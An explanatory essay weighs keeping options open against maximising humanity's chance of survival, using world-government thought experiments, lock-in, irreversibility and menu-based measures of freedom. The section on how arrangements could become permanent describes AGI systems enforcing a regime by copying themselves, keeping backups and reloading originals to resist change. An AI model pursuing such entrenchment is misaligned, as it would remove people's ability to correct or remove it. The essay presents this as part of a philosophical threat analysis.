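# Reversibility and keeping options open as a rival to maximising the chance of survival

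## What is the choice between survival and keeping options open?

Some decisions would make humanity more likely to survive but would also permanently fix how people live or what they value. Philosophers who study the long-term future have often judged such decisions only by their effect on the chance of catastrophe. On a rival view, the ability to change course later also matters, and a society may sometimes do better to accept slightly more danger than to take a safer step it can never reverse. The dispute belongs to ethics and to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty.

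*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a case called Strong World Government. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to unite under one strong authority. If they unite, the risk that bioterrorism wipes out humanity this century falls from 1% to 0%. But civilisation also loses cultural and moral diversity and becomes permanently more authoritarian, which together make it 5% less valuable at all future times.

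Suppose the future is worth 1 if humanity survives without the world government and 0 if humanity goes extinct. Without the government, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving, so the expected value (each outcome's value times its probability, added up) is 0.99. With the government, survival is certain but the future is worth only 0.95, so forming it lowers the expected value by 0.04. The two options are equal when the government removes a risk of exactly 5%, since 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and the government is the better choice when it removes a larger risk. Risks that the government doesn't affect reduce both expected values by the same proportion, so they don't change which option is better.

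The result depends heavily on the 5% loss applying "at all future times". Suppose civilisation lasts a million years at a steady level of value and the government lasts only a century. The loss is then 5% of one ten-thousandth of the total, or 0.0005%, and removing a 1% risk of extinction is easily worth that. The result also depends on the threat lasting only one century. If the same 1% risk recurred every century and only a world government could stop it, humanity's chance of surviving without one would drop below 95% during the sixth century, and for any long future the world government would be the better choice.

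### Catastrophe, lock-in and optionality

The case is an objection to maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern. The rule tells them to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The world government raises that probability from 99% to 100%, so anyone who follows maxipok strictly should support it. MacAskill and Assadi call this "saving the world in a way that makes it worse" in *Against Maxipok*, a summary for Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper. A rule of thumb can be useful despite occasional counterexamples, so how much this one matters depends on how often real decisions resemble it.

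Existential catastrophe is a broader concept than extinction. Bostrom defines it as an event in which intelligent life from Earth either dies out early or permanently and drastically loses its prospects of developing well. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) still uses this definition in *Extinction of the human species*. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples in which people survive but lose those prospects: a collapse so complete that they remain foragers forever, and a "world in chains" under a totalitarian regime with global power. The end of *Homo sapiens*, however, need not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humans might evolve into another species, or be replaced by one, and that little need go wrong from an impartial point of view so long as the successors are intelligent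 and sentient.

Greaves counts a loss as "drastic" if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and suggests 90% as the fraction, while allowing that 50% would also be reasonable. A 5% loss is far below both thresholds, so it doesn't count under maxipok. The choice of threshold matters more for worse governments. A government that made the future 60% less valuable would be an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold. At the 90% threshold, a follower of maxipok would have to accept even that government to eliminate a 1% risk.

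Lock-in is when civilisation enters a state, such as a regime or a set of values, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. A lock-in may be good or bad, and its effects large or small. The world government in the example is a lock-in but not an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi think some lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. The two main mechanisms they have in mind are artificial general intelligence that enforces a constitution indefinitely, and a division of space among groups that can each defend their share. They add that a regime can become locked in by stages. People could still undo it at first, but a dictator might hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and in those twenty acquire the technology to stay in power permanently.

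Lock-in reduces optionality, the range of significantly different futures that a society can still choose and reach. Extinction eliminates optionality, and lock-in can come close to doing so while everybody stays alive. But rejecting the world government may not keep the future open. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are competing nation states already in lock-in* raises the possibility that rival states are already stuck in an arms race that can never end. If they are, the governments in the example face lock-in whether they accept the world government or reject it.

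### When nobody knows whether the government is good

In the original case, everyone knows that safety means a certain and permanent loss of 5%, so the choice is between survival and the quality of the future. The dispute about reversibility is about a second version, which differs only in that nobody yet knows whether the new government's values are good or bad. The important question is then whether people can remove the government once they find out.

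Suppose, using invented figures, that the government's values are equally likely to reduce the future's value by 10% or not at all, so the average loss is still 5%. People learn which is true soon after the founding. One charter makes the government permanent, while another lets people dissolve it, though doing so would bring back the full 1% risk of extinction.

| Choice | Chance of surviving the century | Expected value | Can people undo it? |
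|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 0.99 | Yes |
| Permanent world government | 100% | 0.95 | No |
| World government that people can dissolve | 99.5% | 0.995 | Yes |

The government with an exit has the highest expected value, because people keep it if its values are good (a future worth 1) and drop it if they are bad (0.99 instead of 0.90). But it does not have the highest chance of survival, so someone who cared only about survival would want the exit removed.

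The figures overstate the value of the exit because they assume that people learn the truth early and can leave without losing anything. Two hypothetical cases from Greaves show how an exit can be less useful than this. In the first, a totalitarian regime is highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but rebels have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. Every good future remains possible, but she still counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe because it shifts so much probability from far better futures to far worse ones. In the second, AI technology has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and a resistance movement reasonably hopes to win. Its members would wrongly put "yes" in the last column of the table. An exit may therefore be very unlikely to work, or may not exist even though people reasonably believe it does. Both possibilities affect the break-even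 risk, which is the extra chance of catastrophe at which waiting and committing have equal expected value.

### Moral uncertainty as a reason to decide again

People might be unsure about the government because they cannot predict how it will behave. Or they might know exactly how it will treat dissenters and minority cultures but be unsure how much that matters compared with safety. The second kind of doubt is moral uncertainty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than about morally relevant facts.

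*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) shows how to calculate the value of reducing uncertainty, starting with an ice-cream seller who can reserve a beach stall for $10. He will earn $50 if the day is sunny and nothing if it rains, and he thinks the two are equally likely, so his expected profit from reserving the stall is $15. A perfect forecast would raise his expected profit to $20, because he would stay at home on a rainy day and save the $10. The forecast is therefore worth $5 to him, but it would be worth nothing if he were going to reserve the stall whatever it predicted.

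They then apply the same calculation to moral beliefs. The head of a foundation has $10 million to give either to malaria prevention or to campaigns that move laying hens out of cages. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value, and on balance the malaria grant is the better choice. But if the view she thinks is 1% likely is correct, the campaigns would do 38 times as much good as the malaria grant. Learning for certain which view is correct before she decides would be worth $3.7 million to her. Less reliable learning is worth much less. If philosophical argument reaches the right answer 90% of the time, it is worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth about $299,000, and at 70% nothing, because no finding would then be strong enough to change her decision.

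An irreversible choice stops people from acting on what they later learn about morality, just as a forecast is no use once you have paid for a stall and can't get a refund. Suppose that a century after founding the world government, people realise they had badly underrated diversity. This discovery can improve their future only if they can still act on it, which is a reason to want a second decision later. But if later reflection is no better than the 70% source used at the founding, the second decision will simply repeat the first.

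Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty has any bearing on what people ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view externalism and names Weatherson, Harman and Hedden among its defenders. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs or evidence about everything else, but not on her doubts about the principles. Weatherson argues, in part, that a good person cares about the things that matter, such as other people's welfare, and that caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetishism. The obvious reply is that the true principles are hard to find out, and people still have to decide what to do. Externalism seems less damaging to the case for an exit from the world government than it first looks, because an externalist who doubts how the new regime will behave has a factual reason to want an exit, even if moral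 doubt adds nothing to it.

### Three possible rules

One option is to maximise survival. The narrowest form of this is the principle MacAskill and Assadi call Max-PS, which is to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. They formulate it for people who believe that nothing short of extinction, not even a global dictatorship, makes a difference in the long run. Maxipok is the broader form, and it is easiest to defend if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because a permanent 5% loss would then be rare. Both forms favour the world government in the original case. They can disagree in the second version, where the government has a 2% chance of becoming a permanent totalitarian regime. A follower of maxipok should then reject the government, because it replaces a 1% risk of existential catastrophe with a 2% risk, while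 a follower of Max-PS should still accept it.

Another rule is to maximise expected value, including what options contribute to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the method with a doctor who has three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which. If relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −100, A has an expected value of 90 and B and C each have 0, so she should prescribe A even though she knows that one of the others would do better. Similarly, keeping options open can be the right choice even if another choice would look better in hindsight. Under this rule, an option is valuable only because of what people will do with it, as with the exit in the table. MacAskill and Assadi reason in a similar way, using a formula that separates an action's effect on the chance of catastrophe from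 its effect on how good the future is if catastrophe is avoided. The rule requires many numerical estimates. Under moral uncertainty, these include comparisons between moral theories that may share no common scale, and some philosophers think such comparisons are impossible.

Reversibility could instead stand outside the sum, either as a separate criterion with its own weight or as a constraint that forbids certain steps. Someone who distrusts estimates like the 5% might prefer this. *Beyond Maxipok*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes close to the idea. It proposes steering towards "good reflective governance", in which society reasons well enough to find its own way to a great future, and warns against committing yet to any particular version, because nobody understands what such governance requires. It argues that most other stable states may prevent people from considering things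 properly later. Some of the measures that MacAskill and Assadi suggest would suit both this rule and the previous one, such as treaties that lapse unless states reauthorise them and a temporary ban on settling or acquiring territory in space. Neither work makes reversibility a strict constraint.

The choice between the last two rules matters when the danger is greater. If the risk from bioterrorism is 10%, and the only government on offer is the permanent one, with its average loss of 5%, then refusing it has an expected value of 0.90 and accepting it 0.95. Someone who maximises expected value accepts, and so does someone who maximises survival by the narrow rule. Someone who treats reversibility as a strict constraint refuses, while someone who gives it a separate weight has to decide whether being able to turn back is worth more than 5% of the value of the whole future.

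## When is a choice irreversible?

In one sense every choice is irreversible, because nobody can change the past. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working and can never get those hours back. In another sense almost nothing is irreversible, because with enough time, energy and resources someone could in principle undo the effects of any change, as Pols and Romijn (2017) point out in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*. Neither sense helps anyone decide whether to accept a world government.

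Pols and Romijn suggest treating reversibility as relative to the people affected. Soil erosion is irreversible for a village if the villagers can't restore the soil soon enough to live on it, even though it will recover over geological time. Anyone who calls a choice irreversible therefore needs to say what people would lose, who could restore it, how long that would take and what it would cost.

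*The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 91 articles that rely on one or both concepts and finds that 74.7% give no definition. It also quotes two different definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the panel's fifth assessment report, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In the sixth, recovery has to take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". By analogy, a coup that takes a day to carry out and ten years to undo is irreversible under the first definition, but reversible under the second if the time scale of interest is a century. If the time scale is a million years, even a regime that lasts a thousand years is reversible under the second definition.

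### Losing an option and losing something irreplaceable

Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm have two different things in mind. One comes from economics, where an irreversible investment is a sunk cost. A firm can sell a bond it no longer wants, but it can't recover what it spent on advertising, and by spending the money it gave up the chance to wait and find out whether the campaign would be worthwhile. Similarly, officials who allow drilling in a wilderness before they know what it is worth give up the chance to decide with better information. On this view, they should be willing to pay what Sunstein calls an "irreversibility premium" to keep the decision open.

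The other conception comes from environmental ethics and concerns things that have no real substitute. If a species of tiger dies out, neither money nor another species replaces it. Sunstein argues that people misunderstand this loss if they think of it as just another cost. He doesn't claim that the tigers are infinitely valuable, since people will give up only a certain amount to save a species. Pols and Romijn make a similar point about a community's sacred grove. A newly planted grove might do everything the old one did for the local ecosystem, but it wouldn't be the grove the community valued. Sunstein's later paper *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) adds that a loss can still be irreparable when what people can do about it isn't enough, and that outsiders may never know whether it is enough.

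A choice can be irreversible on one conception but not the other. A firm that sinks money into a factory loses an option but nothing irreplaceable, because one sum of money is as good as another. If people knew for certain that a world government would wipe out a hundred languages, and knew exactly how bad that would be, they would lose something irreplaceable by accepting that government. But the option to decide later would be worth nothing to them, because they would have nothing left to learn.

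The disappearance of the languages is part of what makes the future under the government worse, so the 5% loss should already include it. The lost option is easier to miss, because anyone who treats today's decision as the last one will leave it out. The main argument for preferring reversible choices, beyond preferring good outcomes, therefore depends on the first conception. A defender of the second might reply that nobody can express the loss of a language as a percentage. Sunstein thinks people have to make such trade-offs anyway, and should be clear about what they are giving up.

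On either conception, permanence matters only if the loss is large enough. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein notes, but people don't take special precautions to prevent it.

### Criticism of irreversibility in precautionary principles

The best-known use of the concept in policy is the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Philosophers have criticised both the word "irreversible" and the principle.

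In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. He asks what each sense applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The second question matters because a writer can move from a physical fact to a judgement that something is bad without arguing for that judgement. Buhr and colleagues found that environmental researchers often mix description and evaluation, using "irreversible" to describe a change, condemn it and convey urgency all at once. But some irreversible changes are good, and Pols and Romijn give education as an example.

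*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarises an earlier paper in which Manson objects to the principle itself. He argues that every version of the principle specifies some kind of damage, how much people must know about its causes, and a remedy. The version he calls the catastrophe principle requires the remedy if catastrophic damage is merely possible. But the remedy might also lead to catastrophe. Pascal's wager has the same weakness. Pascal recommended belief in God as a precaution against eternal punishment, but for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only as a precaution.

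A principle against irreversible harm forbids both refusing and accepting the world government, because refusing it might lead to extinction and accepting it would lead to permanent authoritarian rule. An obvious fix is to require some real evidence of a threat before the principle applies. Turner and Hartzell reply that the more evidence the principle requires, the fewer it covers of the uncertain cases it was meant for.

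Sunstein agrees that every option may carry irreversible losses. Countries that burn less fossil fuel to slow climate change may build more nuclear plants, which also carry irreversible risks, and nobody can recover the money spent on cutting emissions. But he keeps a modest version of the principle, in which irreversibility counts against an option without ruling it out. He would have regulators estimate how likely and how large the losses are on each side, and pay extra for flexibility where the estimates support it.

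Pols and Romijn sound much stricter. They propose that governments never implement a policy they expect to cause irreversible social harm. However, they define harm as a *wrongful* setback to someone's interests, so a policy with a strong enough justification does no harm in their sense and isn't banned. One possible justification is the informed consent of the community, and they acknowledge that future generations can't give it. That is a serious problem for a government meant to last forever, since nearly everyone who lived under it would be born after the decision. But the ban wouldn't apply if its supporters could justify it in some other way, for example because it prevents extinction. People would still have to decide whether the extra safety justifies the permanent loss.

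### Cost, time, ability and willingness

If irreversibility comes in degrees, people need a way to compare how irreversible different choices are. Pols and Romijn use three tests: how long the effects last, how much it would take to undo them, and whether anything could replace what people lost. They also stress who is able to act, since a community may be able to reverse a change that individuals can't, and a national government may be able to reverse one that a community can't. With political arrangements, it also matters whether the people who could reverse the change would want to.

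| Case | Cost of reversal | Time needed | Who could reverse it? | Would they want to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No price is enough | Never | Nobody | Nobody is left to want it |
| Permanent regime | Perhaps a war against a far stronger side | Probably never | The rulers, and perhaps nobody else | Probably not, though their subjects might |
| 20-year treaty | Low at expiry, higher before | 20 years at most | The governments that signed it | They can reconsider when it expires |
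| Settled norm | Little money but a lot of persuasion | Often generations | Many people acting together | Usually few of them |

Only extinction is at the extreme in every column. A permanent regime may be completely irreversible for its subjects even though the dictator could abolish it tomorrow. MacAskill and Assadi give two reasons he might never do so. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or he might avoid learning it because he suspects that moral arguments would change his aims.

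Ordinary officials can also become unwilling to reverse a project that engineers could still undo. Sunstein discusses a 1989 court case about development in an unspoiled area, in which Judge Stephen Breyer held that courts should consider the risk that officials will commit themselves to a project before they have studied its environmental effects. Administrators are less likely to abandon a project that is nearly complete than one that has just begun.

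Unwillingness to reverse a choice isn't always a bad sign. Hardly anyone wants to make slavery legal again. If that is because people have thought about it and rejected it, the norm against slavery doesn't deprive them of any option they have reason to want. It would be different if a norm lasted because people who questioned it lost their jobs, or because nobody heard the case against it. Both norms might be equally durable, so an observer would have to find out why people keep them before deciding whether either is a form of lock-in.

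An agreement's effects can long outlast it, so the treaty, which looks like the most reversible of the four, may not be. Pols and Romijn studied foreign biofuel projects in Tanzania, which took over land that local people had used. The projects were very short-lived, but many of their social effects showed signs of lasting. Environmental scientists call a similar pattern hysteresis, in which removing the cause of a change isn't enough to restore the earlier state. A 20-year treaty that allowed countries to claim territory on the Moon could likewise leave behind settlements and claims that nobody was willing to give up. A sunset clause, which ends an agreement on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, would not remove them.

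### How a social arrangement could become permanent

Regimes have ended because rulers died, their successors had different aims, officials disobeyed, or foreign armies invaded. A permanent regime would have to overcome all of these. MacAskill and Assadi think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, might make this possible. They rely on an argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

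In their account, people write a constitution and give AGI systems the job of enforcing it, or the systems set up a government of their own. Unlike human officials, the systems can make exact copies of themselves and keep backups in many places, so they needn't die out and no single attack can destroy them all. They can also reload their original versions to check that their goals haven't changed, which would prevent the slow drift that occurs when each generation of officials trains the next. If the regime also controls the whole world, there is no foreign power to overthrow it.

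The argument is most convincing about drift, and less convincing about whether the constitution would work in the first place. If the constitution contains a mistake, every copy will too, and it may be unclear how to apply a text from this century in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Perfect copying also doesn't remove foreign rivals, who may have AGI of their own.

The second route is through space settlement, and it does not need a single world ruler. Once groups can settle other star systems, they may divide them up. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that whoever holds a star system could probably defend it against a far better-resourced attacker. Attackers would have to travel light years and hit specific targets from far away, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If that is right, the first division of space could last indefinitely,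 and small differences in power during settlement would have permanent effects.

MacAskill and Assadi think that each group's values and system of government would be locked in along with its territory. That seems to also require something like AGI enforcement inside each territory, because secure borders keep out invaders but don't stop the inhabitants from rebelling or changing their minds. The owners could always agree to redraw the borders, though nobody could force them to.

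The third route starts with a temporary regime, like the dictator who uses ten years in power to secure another twenty. Suppose that a world government takes office for ten years and that the threat from bioterrorism will be over by then. Suppose also, using invented figures, that it has a 50% chance of extending its rule by twenty years and, if it does, a 40% chance of acquiring AGI enforcement during those twenty years. On its first day, then, it has a 20% chance of becoming permanent. If permanence would make the future 5% less valuable, the expected loss is 1% of the future's value, which is as bad as the 1% risk of extinction that the government removes. Accepting the government is therefore no better than rejecting it, though it would seem better to someone who assumed that the government would last only ten years.

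If the government does get its extension, the chance of permanence rises to 40%. It would probably also be harder to remove by then than at the beginning, when the need to remove it is least clear. Pols and Romijn observe that an irreversible harm often leaves a community with fewer resources to resist or undo the next one, and a population that has lost its free press or its independent courts is in a similar position.

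### Does everything short of extinction wash out?

All of this assumes that a regime could still matter millions of years later. MacAskill and Assadi call the opposing view persistence skepticism. On this view, the expected effects of dictatorships, world wars and changes in moral values fade, however enormous these events seem at the time, and only extinction makes a lasting difference. A sceptic can accept that history could end up in different places, but thinks that, short of extinction, what happens now makes no predictable difference to how good things are in the far future.

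If the 5% loss from the world government faded in this way, removing a 1% risk of extinction would easily outweigh it, as it did when the government lasted only a century. The sceptic would therefore accept the government. Some argue that a stable world government would have the lowest risk of extinction in the long run, and if they are right, the sceptic would have a further reason to accept it.

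Persistence skepticism supports Max-PS, which counts only the survival of civilisation, rather than the broader rule, maxipok. Maxipok also includes preventing permanent dictatorships, and a persistence skeptic doesn't believe any dictatorship would be permanent. Under Max-PS, work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would no longer be a priority, because a civilisation that humans had started would continue even if AI systems killed every human.

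If the sceptic is right, every social arrangement is reversible in the long run and extinction is the only irreversible outcome. Avoiding irreversible outcomes would then require the same choices as maximising the chance of survival, so much of the conflict between reversibility and survival would also disappear.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that AGI and space settlement could make some arrangements last. Many past regimes faded, but all of them depended on people who died and on institutions that changed as new people took over. If AGI enforcement works as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, these cases are weak evidence that regimes using it would also fade.

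The sceptic also needs to be fairly confident that the loss would fade, and showing that most regimes fade is not enough. In the original case, if the 5% loss has a 20% chance of being permanent and otherwise fades away, the expected loss is again about 1%, enough to cancel the benefit of the government. If the government would make the future 50% less valuable, a 2% chance of permanence is enough. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that some lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, but their estimate covers lock-in of any kind and doesn't give the chance that a particular government would last.

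Supporters of the lock-in claim have acknowledged how uncertain it is. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* names lock-in as one of the weakest points in the blog's own series arguing that this century may be the most important in history. It calls the series' main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel has since developed the argument about AGI enforcement with two others, so the case now has more support, but nobody has yet seen such a regime operate.

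Even if some arrangements can last, people today may not be able to predict which ones, or do much to change them. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers this doubt about tractability the strongest argument against giving priority to improving the futures in which humanity survives. It differs from the sceptic's objection because someone who raises it can accept that a choice made now might be permanent, and instead question whether anyone could tell in advance.

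## What does it mean to have more options, and can it be measured?

Anyone who wants to keep options open needs to know which of two situations leaves more open. Since at least the 1960s, economists have studied a small version of this problem. They compare menus, or "opportunity sets", from which somebody will later pick one item. A permanent world government is like a menu with one item, and a government people can dissolve is like a menu with two.

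### Counting options

The simplest measure is the number of items on the menu. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived this measure from three conditions on a consistent ranking of menus:

- Anonymity: all menus with only one item offer the same freedom, whatever the item is.
- Monotonicity: adding a second item to a one-item menu always increases freedom.
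- Independence: adding the same new item to two menus, or removing an item they share, never changes how they rank against each other.

Ranking menus by the number of items they contain is the only rule that satisfies all three conditions. Suppose there are four items, a, b, c and d. By anonymity, {a} and {c} offer equal freedom, so by independence {a, b} and {c, b} do too. Likewise, {b} equals {d}, so {b, c} equals {d, c}. Therefore {a, b} equals {c, d}, although they have no item in common, and the same steps work for larger menus of equal size. Monotonicity makes {a, b} better than {a}, and by independence {a, b, c} is then better than {a, c}. A larger menu therefore always offers more freedom, whatever items it contains.

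The usual objection to counting options is that near-duplicates add little choice. Suppose a traveller can take a blue train, and the railway adds a red one that leaves at the same time. She gains almost nothing, whereas a bus would have given her a real alternative. This example violates independence. By anonymity, a blue train alone and a bus alone offer equal freedom, but once the red train is added to both menus, the menu with the bus offers more choice. One could count groups of similar items instead, but somebody would have to decide how similar two items must be to share a group. Grouping also leaves out degrees of similarity, since a train is more like a bus than like staying at home.

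Duplicates can still be useful, as the red train is on the day the blue one breaks down. Persson (2016), in *Option value, substitutable species and ecosystem services*, discusses consumers who switched to other fish when overfishing threatened cod. Persson concludes that people were lucky to have an alternative, and that a replaceable species is still valuable as insurance because conditions change. It is worth less, though, than a species that nothing could replace.

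A more basic problem is that counting ignores quality. Amartya Sen compares a menu of "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" options with one of "bad", "awful" and "dismal" options, and counting ranks the two equally. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces this mainly to anonymity. If anonymity is kept, weakening the other two conditions still allows only rankings that count items up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. Such rankings may be the best anyone can do without information about the items, but people usually know something about them.

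Many people seem to think of freedom as the number of options available. In *Freedom counts*, a study by Ferreira and colleagues, a large majority of participants in several countries used rules based on menu size when they ranked menus by freedom. Their rules varied much more when they ranked menus by welfare. So people may agree that one situation offers more freedom and still disagree about whether it is better.

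### Preference for flexibility

Economists traditionally value a menu by its best item. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate who will choose civil engineering. If her preference is fixed and known, she loses nothing when every other career disappears. But if she might come to prefer teaching, having both options is worth something to her.

Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (published in 1964), treated planning as a choice of which options to keep for a later self whose preferences are still uncertain. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned the idea into a theorem. He considers a person who has a complete and transitive ranking of all the menus that can be drawn from a finite list of items, and he adds two conditions. The first is that a menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. The second is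 that if adding some items to a menu makes it no better, adding them must still make no difference after the menu has grown in other ways. In symbols, if A is as good as A ∪ B, then A ∪ C is as good as A ∪ B ∪ C, for every C.

Anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if she were uncertain about her future tastes and maximised the expected value of the best item:

V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

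Here s is a possible future taste, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is the value of item x to someone with that taste. She finds the best item on menu A for each taste, multiplies its value by the probability of that taste, and adds up the results.

Suppose a couple are buying a holiday ticket months ahead. By the summer they will want either rest or exercise, and they think the two are equally likely. A beach is worth 10 to them if they want rest and 0 if they want exercise, and the reverse is true of mountains. A lake is worth 6 either way. Some tickets let them choose the destination on the day.

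| Ticket | Best item if they want rest | Best item if they want exercise | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Mountains | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Lake | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Beach or lake | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Mountains or lake | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Beach or mountains | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If they have to commit now, the lake is the best choice. But if their ticket already covers the beach and the mountains, adding the lake is worth nothing, because they would never go there. The value of an option therefore depends on what else is available. The lake alone is better than the beach alone, but adding the mountains to both tickets reverses the order, which violates independence. Counting destinations also ranks the three two-destination tickets equally, although the one covering the beach and the mountains is clearly better.

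The earlier calculation for a world government with an exit has the same form, with the government's good or bad values in place of the couple's two moods.

The theorem describes how a person ranks menus, but it doesn't show that she has any particular beliefs. Sadowski (2013) points out in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that standard versions of the model can't separate tastes from beliefs. If the couple were half as likely to want rest but cared twice as much about getting it, the beach would add the same amount to a ticket's value. Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that a preference for larger menus also fits a person who is extremely pessimistic about her future tastes and doesn't average over them. So even if a society consistently preferred to keep options open, that preference alone wouldn't show how likely it thought each future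 was.

People who distrust the probabilities can use a weaker test, which Foster calls effective freedom. One menu offers more than another if its best item is at least as good as the other's best item under every possible taste, and better under at least one. By this test, a ticket for the beach or mountains offers more than a ticket for the lake. But without probabilities, many pairs of menus can't be ranked. For example, the lake alone can't be ranked against the beach alone, since each is better under one taste.

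Applying this to moral uncertainty requires distinguishing a discovery from a change of taste. If people find out in a century that they had underrated diversity, being able to act on the discovery is good by today's standards too. Economists have a separate measure, called quasi-option value, for the value of learning before an irreversible step. If propaganda instead makes people fond of dictatorship, their ancestors had no obvious reason to leave that choice open for them. The formula gives the right answer only if u measures what is worth choosing, and even then later generations might not choose it.

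### Do options matter for their own sake?

In Kreps's model, an option is only a means to a better outcome. Sen thinks freedom also matters in other ways. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2020) quotes his example of someone who would choose to read *Cymbeline* on a Sunday, but whom other people order to read it. She reads the same book but has still lost some freedom. Sen adds that it would be absurd to call her as unfree as if they had made her read a matinee idol's memoirs. How much freedom she has therefore depends partly on what she would have chosen.

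The philosopher Ian Carter wants a measure that ignores the value of the options. In Costella's interview with him, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), he argues that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning that it is good to have more of it whatever one is free to do. If people measured freedom by how good the options were, they could list the value of each option and stop talking about freedom overall. Carter adds up the combinations of actions that a person could perform together without other people preventing her, rather than single options, and allows for how likely others are to prevent her. He also thinks that Pattanaik and Xu's conditions conflate freedom, choice and freedom of choice.

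Gustafsson argues that freedom of choice has no value in itself, because five plausible conditions on that value contradict each other. He uses a choice between buying insurance and going without it, about which reasonable people can differ, and adds free insurance, which everyone should prefer to both. His conditions are:

- A choice between buying and skipping offers better freedom than having to buy.
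- Options that no rational person would take add nothing.
- Adding options never makes freedom worse.
- One-item menus are equal, because they offer no choice.
- "At least as good freedom as" is transitive.

Adding "buy" and "skip" to a menu with only free insurance, {free}, makes it neither better nor worse, because nobody should take either. The enlarged menu is at least as good as {buy, skip}, which is better than {buy}. So {free} offers more freedom than {buy}, even though they should offer equal freedom because each has only one item.

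The philosopher Thomas Hurka would deny that inferior options add nothing. He thinks it is good to determine facts about the world, and someone who chooses one of ten options also determines that the other nine don't happen. Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss lets her take any lower salary she likes. It is hard to believe that her life goes better because she can turn down a hundred pay cuts. Counting options avoids the contradiction in the same way, since it gives credit for every option, and Carter's measure presumably would too. So the belief that freedom is valuable in itself can be consistent, but keeping it consistent in this way means valuing options that nobody has reason to take.

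Experiments suggest that the belief is common. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013) found that the large majority of subjects valued the right to make a decision more than the benefits it brought them could explain. Gustafsson could accept this as evidence of what people want and still think they are mistaken.

The disagreement matters when people have to trade survival for options. Suppose a permanent world government again removes a 1% risk of extinction, and gives people exactly the lives and institutions they would have chosen without it. Someone who values options only as a means loses nothing by accepting, and should accept even if the government removed a much smaller risk. Someone else might think that being free to choose is worth 2% of the value of the future. If a future with that freedom is worth 1, refusing has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting has 0.98, so she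 refuses. If the risk were 5%, refusing would be worth only 0.95 and she would accept. Extinction would also end everyone's freedom, so even someone who cares only about freedom has a strong reason to want humanity to survive. The 2% is invented, and she can't work out the right figure from any of the theorems about menus.

### Which reachable futures should count?

Counting options leads to strange recommendations when the options are futures for a whole civilisation. Engineered pathogens make more futures reachable, including several in which nearly everyone dies, so destroying the pathogens would reduce the count. The count also depends on how people describe the futures, since a dictatorship with a hundred possible dictators could count as one future or a hundred.

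A terrible option is harmless if people can always decline it. Foster cites the economist Walter Bossert's criticism that counting options assumes people completely control their choices and never end up with an unwanted option by accident. Foster adds that without this control, a worse-than-average option lowers the value of the set if chance makes the choice, and only the worst option matters if a mortal enemy does. A civilisation probably has more control than in either case, but it can still stumble into a war that nobody wanted, or lose control to a small group.

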